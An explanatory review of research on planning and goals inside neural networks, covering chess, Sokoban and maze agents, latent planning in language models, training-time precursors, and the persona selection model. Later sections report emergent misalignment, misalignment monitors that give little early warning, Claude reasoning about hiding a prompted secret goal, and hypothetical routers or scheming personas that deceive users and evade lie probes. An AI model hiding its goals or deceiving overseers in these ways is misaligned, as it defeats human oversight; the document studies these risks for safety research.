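The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the next most influential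 square would lower it only to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to that of the first move. Its strength in a given position is a single number, one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could predict the follow-up move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

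These results come from 22,500 puzzles that the researchers chose from a set of 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version didn't. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

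A network may also look ahead and then not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner's tests to puzzles it calls "forgotten" to find out whether the look-ahead failed or something overrode it. According to its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead". Someone who saw only the network's final choice might wrongly conclude that it hadn't looked ahead.

In a blog post also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner describes the chess results as interesting science but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

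### Looking for a goal to redirect

In Sokoban and chess, the goal is always the same. Another experiment used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher trained a transformer with about five million weights on a billion steps of the game, then tried to find and change whatever represented its current goal.

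Probes trained on the agent's activations could predict quite well which item it would gather or make next. But probes given only the agent's view of the game did just as well, because the sensible next action is often obvious. Steering the activations in the directions the first probes had learned didn't change what the agent pursued.

Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, each with a single reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. Transplanting the weights for two tasks usually made the agent pursue both.

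The researcher thinks these weights are more likely to strengthen reflexes, which switch on under the right conditions, than to store the agent's goals. The reflexes are only partly redirectable, since it isn't clear that the method could make the agent pursue an arbitrary goal it hadn't picked up in training. The researcher also didn't find a general planner that could be given a new goal. Still, the agent has to make a stone pickaxe before it can mine iron, and someone watching it do both could easily think it was following a long-range plan.

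### Language models that choose a word in advance

A language model can also choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it. In the same work as their Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model reached that word. Intervening on such features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so the model had apparently picked its rhyme first and then written a line to fit.

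Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write the word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

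Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless it has already selected the noun. The largest model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

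In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "an". Removing such features made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which failed far more often. They seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism, and far fewer of these features are active when they fail.

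Hanna and Ameisen consider two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, but when they froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained, the interventions did much less. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. That is much less plausible for another task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. Smaller models can work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog". However, steering with the features often made models write the planned word but seldom the article before it, which fits less well with planning.

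The Qwen models did much less planning when they wrote rhymes. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with a true rhyme, but it usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line only near the end. When the researchers replaced the representation of that sound with a different one, the larger models ended on the new sound about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the models didn't choose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. With the new sound still in place, they were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from their original line as from the line they had written after the change.

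Longer-range backward planning was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers occasionally found features that prepared for a word slightly ahead, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The text in ordinary pretraining is fixed, so a model is given the "an" before "accountant" even if it would have written "a". This may put little pressure on it to plan backwards, choosing earlier words to fit a later one. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text makes it continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen think may create more pressure to plan. Their results therefore can't establish how far ahead larger models plan after more of this training.

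Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three open families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to find where models store the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the activations at the line break before it. The probe may have detected a plan, or only information about the first line that had collected there and that the model didn't use.

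To test whether language models plan a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet, researchers took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the line break in a single layer redirected the rhyme up to 63% of the time. Replacing them in all layers redirected it 67% of the time, compared with at most 7% in any of the other 13 models. Most of those models responded only when the researchers changed the activations at the last word of the first line, so they seem to look back at that word when they produce the rhyme.

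Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, parts of the network that move information between tokens. Altering the information these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, while altering randomly chosen heads never did. The study used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. It also didn't establish whether Gemma writes the rest of the line to suit the rhyme, as Claude appeared to do.

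### A goal that comes from the prompt

Writing a couplet requires planning only a few words ahead. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the longer task of finding its way across a grid. They made ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. All of its moves were optimal on grids without walls, compared with 67% in mazes with only one route between any two squares.

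The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, this network labelled 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were often missing walls, but the best guesses for the positions of the player and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

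A model with an imprecise internal map might make a move that is wrong on the real grid but sensible on its map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
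| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from a poor map, not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches could be luck, because often two of the four possible moves lead towards the goal. The real grid also accounts for the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map at every size. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced a blurred position to a single square, and the match improved when they allowed several candidate squares.

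They also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their decoder had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own first guesses. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row right 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat, since a route may well go straight for several squares.

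After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The reconstructed map also became less accurate. The model may represent a rough route at first and mainly the next step by the end of its reasoning.

None of this shows that the model uses the map or the plan to choose its moves. In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a grid where the player or the goal was in a different place. The model's move changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Changing one layer at the kind of position where the probes had worked had no effect, and they leave the causal question open.

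The model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which doesn't fit well with a plan to reach the goal square. In another version of the task, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. The researchers suspect that a learned association between keys and progress in games sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. Nobody asked the model to get the key, but its tendency to do so is visible in its moves.

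### How far a plan is from a goal

Nobody programmed these networks to plan or rewarded them for planning itself. Some learned to plan because it helped them score well, which supports part of what Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019. This doesn't mean that every network will learn to plan. People use Sokoban and chess to study planning because both are hard to play well without it, and most of the open language models could write rhymes without planning ahead, by looking back at the previous line.

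The plans also serve the current task. A Qwen model completes its plan to write "accountant" two tokens later. GPT-OSS-20B heads for the goal square because the prompt tells it to. The Sokoban network comes closest to having a goal of its own, since it pursues its goal on every board without a prompt, even after researchers interfere. But its developers trained it to pursue that goal, which applies only to Sokoban. None of these experiments found a goal that persists across unrelated tasks without anyone asking for it.

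Researchers also mostly looked where behaviour already suggested planning. Guez and colleagues reported that networks benefited from thinking time. Five years passed before anyone read a plan from such a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and a good rhyme suggests that the writer thought ahead. Studies of cases chosen this way can't establish how often networks plan when nothing in their behaviour suggests it.

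Rhyming couplets show that models can differ internally in ways a reader couldn't detect from the poems. Gemma 3 27B and the largest Qwen and Llama models can all write a second line that rhymes with the first, but only Gemma relies on rhyme information it has stored at the line break.

Plans that nobody suspects are much harder to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples. In Sokoban, researchers knew that a plan would consist of moves and pushes, so they could label every square with the next move or push there.

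## Whether internal change comes before behavioural change in training

In the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied, the plan became readable at about the point in training when extra thinking time began to help. Researchers have since made this kind of comparison for many networks. They save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at many points during training, and measure both the internals and the behaviour of each copy to see when each changes. If agency can form before it shows, a measure of it inside the network should change before the network's behaviour does.

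A network's weights and input fully determine its outputs, so every lasting change in behaviour requires some internal change. The weights also change at every training step, even when nothing notable is happening. Saying that the internals changed first therefore means little unless someone identifies a particular internal property and shows that it predicts a particular behaviour.

Whether internal change appears to come first also depends on how finely researchers measure internals and behaviour. In the earlier example of a hidden threshold, output probabilities revealed a change that the actions didn't. Pairing a sensitive probe with a pass-or-fail test of behaviour will often make the internal change look early. Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs, with different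 random starting weights, for each size of the Pythia language models. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Researchers therefore have to measure internals and behaviour in the same run, and repeat the comparison over several runs.

### Skills that build up out of sight

The classic examples of internal change coming first are tasks where partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity problems. The network is given a string of ones and zeros and has to answer whether the number of ones in a few unmarked positions is odd or even. If there are three such positions, a network that has found only two still does no better than chance, because the third digit determines whether the total is odd or even. Accuracy stays at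 chance for a long time and then rises sharply, but the weights make steady progress towards the right positions throughout.

Neel Nanda and colleagues studied delayed generalisation in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a third. It soon memorised its training examples, but it began to solve new ones only much later, and rather suddenly. The researchers worked out the method the finished network used, then traced its development through earlier checkpoints and found that it had been growing well before accuracy on new problems jumped. They could measure this only because they already knew how the finished mechanism worked.

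In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for precursors more widely. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, parity, addition, remainders and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a skill as acquired once a model got at least half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. Models met this threshold in 142 of the combinations.

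One of Billa's internal measures estimates how many dimensions a model's activations really use on a task. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the activations' spread that lie along each direction, the estimate is

exp( −*p*₁ ln *p*₁ − *p*₂ ln *p*₂ − … ).

Activations that spread equally along two directions score 2, while a split of 90% to 10% scores about 1.4. The score fell sharply for every task during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps. On remainder problems, it fell to about 2 in models of every size. The score then recovered, and the models learned the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication) after the low point. The smallest model, for example, didn't learn two-digit addition until step 5,700.

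The low point is of limited use as a warning because it comes early for every task, so it will precede anything a model learns late. It also didn't predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first. Billa found the same fall and recovery in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a set of logic puzzles, about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve them. But the 410-million-parameter Pythia showed the same pattern and never really learned to solve the puzzles. Its score peaked at 28% and later dropped to 4%.

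Billa's probes are more informative because they test for the answers themselves. At each checkpoint, Billa used a probe to predict the correct next token of the answer from the last layer's activations. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five tokens, it got none of the answers right, but the probe identified the correct token 81% of the time. Just before it learned two-digit addition, the model scored 43% and the probe 75%. Billa found such a gap for all eight tasks in all five model sizes probed.

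Billa warns that the probe's success shows only that the information is present, "not that the model can use it". On number comparison, the probe scored well even when the model's weights were random, so the probe was computing some of the answer itself. The two percentages also measure different things, because the model had to get the whole answer right and the probe only one token. A probe that gets each token right 81% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five tokens right only 35% of the time. That is still better than the model, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the raw percentages.

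Billa also recorded the probability that the models gave to the correct answers. The logarithm of this probability got halfway from its starting value to its final value 3 to 15 times sooner than accuracy reached 50%. The table shows how often the low point in dimensions still came before each outward sign of the skill on the hard tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Log-probability a quarter of the way | Log-probability halfway | Log-probability three quarters of the way | Accuracy of 50% |
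|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

If the halfway point counts as the first outward sign, the internal measure usually does not come first in the three larger models. Billa prefers accuracy because a model at the halfway point typically gets no more than 15% of answers right, so it can't yet do the task. That is a good reason to use accuracy to judge when a skill arrives. But the probabilities have to count when judging whether anything was visible from outside, and they often moved before the internal measure did.

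### Getting a hidden skill to show itself

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a network is able to use what it has learned. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which weren't in the training data. Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 steps in some of the five training runs and never worked in the others. When they strengthened the representation of "blue" inside the network, it could produce small blue circles from about 6,000 steps in every run, but nothing they tried worked before that point.

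The networks therefore had the skill about 2,000 steps before ordinary requests could bring it out. But asking for a more intense blue worked just as early, so the skill could be detected without access to the network's internals if the request was worded differently. In another experiment, with photographs of faces, ordinary requests for a woman in a hat still failed after two million steps, although changing the internal representation could produce such an image.

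### Fine-tuning and refusals

Whether a model refuses a harmful request is better evidence of its preferences than whether it can multiply. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At each checkpoint, they treated the activations for 250 prompts as a cloud of points. They joined points within a certain distance of each other and recorded which clusters and loops appeared and vanished as that distance grew. This describes the cloud's shape, and comparing checkpoints shows how fast the shape is changing.

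The shape changed most within roughly the first 20 steps, yet the three base models refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout. Only Phi-3-mini, which was already instruction-trained, began to refuse noticeably more often, at rates between 8% and 40%.

The refusal rate is too coarse a measure to show that the model reorganised itself with no external sign. The researchers measured refusals on only 60 prompts, so 2–3% means one or two refusals. They also compared the models' next-token probabilities at successive checkpoints, for three models and three kinds of training data, and these did change. The internal change peaked at the same checkpoint as the change in these probabilities in four of the nine cases, and one checkpoint (five training steps) earlier in the other five.

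The early burst of change was also statistically indistinguishable across the three kinds of training data. An observer could have told from it that the model was changing, but not whether it was becoming more helpful or more harmless.

### When broad misbehaviour appears

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its timing matters because training on a narrow task produces a broad tendency absent from the training examples.

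In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences. For a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both of their training runs.

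For each of the seven runs in which misalignment had appeared, the researchers then found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. By then it had learned 93% of the narrow task on average, with a range from 75% to 100%. In most of these runs, developers could have stopped early and kept nearly all of the skill without the misbehaviour. Stopping early didn't work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, after only 38.6% of the training progress on average.

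The 93% figure marks when misbehaviour became statistically noticeable, so a smaller tendency may have existed earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein measured only behaviour, so their results fit both a broad change that forms late and one that forms early inside the model but takes time to affect its answers.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked changes inside language models during fine-tuning. They located directions in the activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For harmlessness, for instance, they compared a model's activations after telling it to be safe with its activations after telling it there were no safety constraints. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A statistical model,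 fitted separately for each language model on other fine-tuning runs, used the seven measurements to estimate how often the language model would misbehave.

The monitor raised an alarm when this estimate passed 6%. On unseen fine-tuning datasets, it missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where the real rate was above 6% and gave false alarms at 2.0% of the rest. But it gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after in four.

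This doesn't rule out an earlier precursor, because the researchers fitted the monitor to estimate misbehaviour at the current checkpoint. A monitor that did this perfectly would never detect misbehaviour early. Someone looking for a precursor would have to fit the monitor to behaviour at later checkpoints and separate dangerous changes from ordinary ones. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on harmless answers to questions about extreme sports, the activations of one Llama model moved 72% as far as they did when it was trained on dangerous answers to the same questions. Distance alone would have been misleading, but the two changes still differed in their pattern across the seven traits.

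The evidence for another reported internal signal is weaker. An earlier group found that the weights change direction sharply during fine-tuning at about the time misalignment appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They saw one at about step 200, but it didn't correspond to the rate of misaligned answers. It also didn't recur when they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again.

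Rao and colleagues nearly drew the wrong conclusion about behaviour as well. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and prevent further bad advice from misaligning it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

### Better answers with no change in the probe

Behaviour can also change while the internal property that researchers are tracking stays the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B during reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The model's first-try accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 94.5% of them early in this training and 96.9% at the end. It could therefore already solve nearly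 all the problems some of the time, and training mainly made it more likely to do so on the first try.

The researchers also planted mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe for the add-3 mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. The score should have risen if better reasoning had depended on a clearer internal representation of mistakes.

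The model had changed internally. A different probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, but only from the activations at the final answer. At the intermediate reasoning steps, it did little better than chance. A researcher who had monitored only the representation of mistakes would have had no warning that the answers were about to improve. The study covers one small model and one kind of task, and its first checkpoint comes 200 steps into this training, so it would miss any earlier changes.

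### Measuring the start of a goal

These studies document internal precursors of skills, at least when the skills are measured as pass or fail, but not of goals. Billa could probe for the product of two numbers because every multiplication has a right answer, whereas there is no equivalent set of right answers for a model's goals.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter base model on software bugs. Each attempt began with a few steps from another model's work, which the base model then continued. Its first-try success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage of training that introduced records of agents at work, along with much longer texts. The rise shows when the model became much better at pursuing a task someone gave it, but, like the growth of latent planning with model size, it doesn't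 show that the model had any aim of its own.

The closest thing to a checkpoint study of goals is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and in a random place in the others. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left area and took the cheese if it lay on the way. In the last stage, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. An observer could reasonably infer a different goal at each stage.

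The researchers tracked an internal measure of how complex the network's solution was. It rose as the mouse's performance improved, not before. In the last stage it fell slowly while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so an internal change need not mean that behaviour is about to change.

This grid would be a good place to look for the precursor of a goal. It allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so researchers can measure every outward sign by computing the mouse's action probabilities in each one. They could train a few hundred copies of one partly trained network, so that the activations remain comparable, and vary how often the cheese is away from the corner. Some copies should end up heading for the corner and others for the cheese, although both goals require the same moves whenever the cheese is in the corner.

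At every checkpoint, the researchers would record activations and action probabilities from games with the cheese in the corner. They would use half of the copies to fit two predictors of where the mouse goes when the cheese is somewhere else, one based on the activations and one on the probabilities. They would then test both on the other half. If the activations predicted this better, the network would contain evidence of its goal that was missing from its behaviour in games with the cheese in the corner.

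To find out whether a goal forms before it shows anywhere, researchers would need to have the predictors forecast the goal the mouse will have at later checkpoints. The second predictor would now get the action probabilities from all 14,520 arrangements. If the activations still gave a better forecast, they would be carrying an internal precursor of the goal. Researchers would need to repeat this with different starting networks and save checkpoints often enough to detect a precursor that appears only shortly before the behaviour changes.

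The researchers would also have to intervene on this part of the activations to confirm that it steers the mouse. They could train another set of copies on games where reaching the cheese earns no reward, since an internal change that also appears in those copies probably has little to do with a goal of reaching the cheese.

The same experiment on a language model would be harder to interpret, because nobody can list every possible prompt the way they can list every position on a grid. Researchers could compare the model's internals only with the outward signs they had found. As with the image generators, a more forceful request might have revealed what the internals showed just as early.

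## Whether a language model has agency apart from the assistant character

If researchers found a goal forming inside a language model, they would still have to work out whose goal it was. A model that continues a story about two rivals for a job has to represent what each rival wants, but that doesn't imply that the model wants the job. The assistant that people talk to may be a character in much the same sense, so a goal in the activations could belong to the assistant, to some other character, or to the network that produces them all.

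### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their account the persona selection model. During pre-training, a network learns to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the network writes in a dialogue with a user. On this account, one can predict what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

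The formal version treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose the network initially assigns a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it means well. A malicious assistant would slip a security hole into a program 50% of the time, and a well-meaning one would leave a hole 5% of the time. Training on one program with a hole raises the chance that the Assistant is malicious to 9%, and training on a second raises it to 50%. The network would then often write a malicious Assistant in conversations unrelated to code.

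This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment. If the user asks for insecure code, malicious and non-malicious assistants would both supply it, so the training example provides no evidence of malice. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misbehaviour.

One reader of the essay by Marks and colleagues objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so one might have expected a network trained on it to become careless. The reader would find surprising predictions made in advance much more convincing. Someone points out in reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since about one in six gives everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason. The reader concedes that another result is harder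 to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and put the number of US states at 38.

The theory also affects what counts as evidence of a hidden goal. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence that broke off before naming the Assistant's secret goal. Claude completed it with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to hide this goal, and gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, so the network probably produced a goal that suits a fictional AI with a secret. Such a completion is therefore weak evidence that the model had the goal before it was prompted.

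### What might be behind the character

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. On one view, the network has its own aims, which need not resemble any human's, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. People who hold this view often compare the network to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, knowing the Assistant's character isn't enough to predict what the system will do, and the network might drop the character entirely in some extreme and unfamiliar situation. A schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes could be a shoggoth, but it could also be an Assistant whose character is deceitful.

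The view at the other extreme is that the network is a neutral simulator with no aims. Marks and colleagues compare it to an operating system, and say that it no more controls the Assistant for its own ends than the laws of physics control people. In the strict version of this view, a post-trained network still only predicts text. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content. In both versions, the network should have no goals when it writes text that involves no character with goals.

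*Where is the Mind?* (2026) likewise describes the model as a simulator rather than a mind. *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* argues that a network could role-play a shoggoth as easily as a friendly assistant, so there is no reason to think the shoggoth is more real than the assistant. It suggests picturing the network as "a giant pile of masks" with nobody underneath.

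A third possibility is that another humanlike character is playing the Assistant. This makes no difference if the actor always stays faithful to the part. An unfaithful actor could use the part to serve its own interests, like someone playing Hamlet who has the prince call for higher pay for actors. *how persona training could fail* illustrates how long this could go unnoticed. A film producer pays an actor to copy everything done by a man whose parent is dying, and after a week no observer can tell which of them is really grieving. Then a doctor offers each of them a cure for the parent for $100,000. The man pays at once and the actor refuses. On this view, the Assistant's behaviour would be most likely to change when good behaviour conflicts with the interests of whoever is playing it.

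The direction might also come from patterns of storytelling that the network has learned. A network trained on many novels might generate an Assistant who is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt, as the main character of *Breaking Bad* does. The Assistant would not be planning this change, so examining its intentions early in a conversation would not reveal it.

### An aim that no character has

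Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between the shoggoth and the neutral simulator, which they call a router. It is a mechanism that chooses which persona the network writes. If a company post-trained an assistant to keep users talking for as long as possible, the network might learn to maintain a set of personas with different personalities and interests, continually estimate how likely it is that the user is getting bored, and switch personas when that estimate is high enough.

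As an invented example, suppose the user has a 5% chance of leaving after each of a persona's first ten replies and a 30% chance after each later one. With one persona, the conversation lasts about 10 replies on average. If the network switches personas after every tenth reply, and the user's interest starts afresh each time, the chance of leaving after each reply stays at 5% and the average doubles to 20 replies.

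None of these personas has to want the user to stay. One might care about football and another about cooking, and both could honestly deny trying to prolong the conversation. The aim exists only in the rule for switching between personas. Someone reading one conversation might see nothing odd in a change of tone, but someone comparing thousands could notice that the changes tend to come just as users lose interest. So this kind of agency would leave an external sign, but questioning the Assistant would not reveal it.

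A router could also deceive people without any character lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. One commenter suggests checking whether a probe trained to detect ordinary lying by the Assistant would also detect this switch. The probe might well miss the switch, since there is no lying character for the network to represent.

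Something similar may already happen when chatbots agree with whatever their users believe. *selection pressures on lm personas* suggests that some of this is the character pretending to agree, but that much of it may come from the network selecting a character who sincerely holds the user's opinions, because it predicts that the user is talking to someone like that.

The router's agency is limited. It is crude compared with the personas it selects, so it may fail in situations unlike those in training, and its aim is probably easy to guess from what training rewarded. It can also act only through a persona. But a router need not stay crude. The commenter who proposed the probe test also asks why there wouldn't be a continuum from the simplest router to a full shoggoth, perhaps depending on the amount of post-training. The person replying accepts that there could be.

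### Reasons to expect agency to stay within characters

Reinforcement learning can produce agency without characters. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without training on any human games. The Sokoban networks also planned, though they were never trained on human text. Marks and colleagues nevertheless give two reasons to think language models are different.

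First, post-training may add little that is new. The more of the finished model's computation comes from the base model, the less room there is for post-training to create a new agent. The evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pre-training data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

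The other reason is that reusing personas is an easy way to do what post-training rewards. The network has already learned general machinery for portraying agents by predicting human text, so it only needs to fill in the details of one. Nearly all post-training also consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have written the replies. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of growing new ones from scratch.

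This argument is convincing about where training would start, but less convincing about where it would end up. Training could keep a model's existing structures and change what they do, much as a wing works differently from an arm even though the two have the same bones.

### What models write outside dialogues

The rival views make different predictions about text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. Claude continued the text as a base model might. It treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook file and produced the technical settings that would normally come next, rather than a poem.

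This occasionally happens even within a dialogue. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, apparently treating the whole exchange as part of a program.

Marks and colleagues take completions like these as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because post-trained models typically show no more sign of coherent goals outside dialogues than base models do. This is evidence against an agent that pursues its aims in everything it writes, but much weaker evidence against one that has nothing to gain from pursuing them in a file about cats.

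The coin toss is one of the exceptions. Researchers paired each of five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had preferred in earlier tests with each of five that it had disliked. They wrote two messages for each of the 25 pairs, one with the preferred task under heads and one with it under tails, so that a bias toward the word "heads" could not explain the result. They then compared only the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". In the message about poisoning a water supply, these were 88% and 1%, so the preferred outcome had about 99% of their combined probability.

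The preference held across the 50 messages. This is surprising because the unfinished sentence is the user's, and post-training concentrates on the Assistant's replies. A network that was only predicting text should assign equal probability to both outcomes of a coin flip, as the base model typically did.

Marks and colleagues describe three explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, as the shoggoth view suggests. It may have learned to write stories in which events generally turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, including the words it writes for users, in which case the network could still be a simulator with no aims of its own. They don't think the result strongly favors any of the three.

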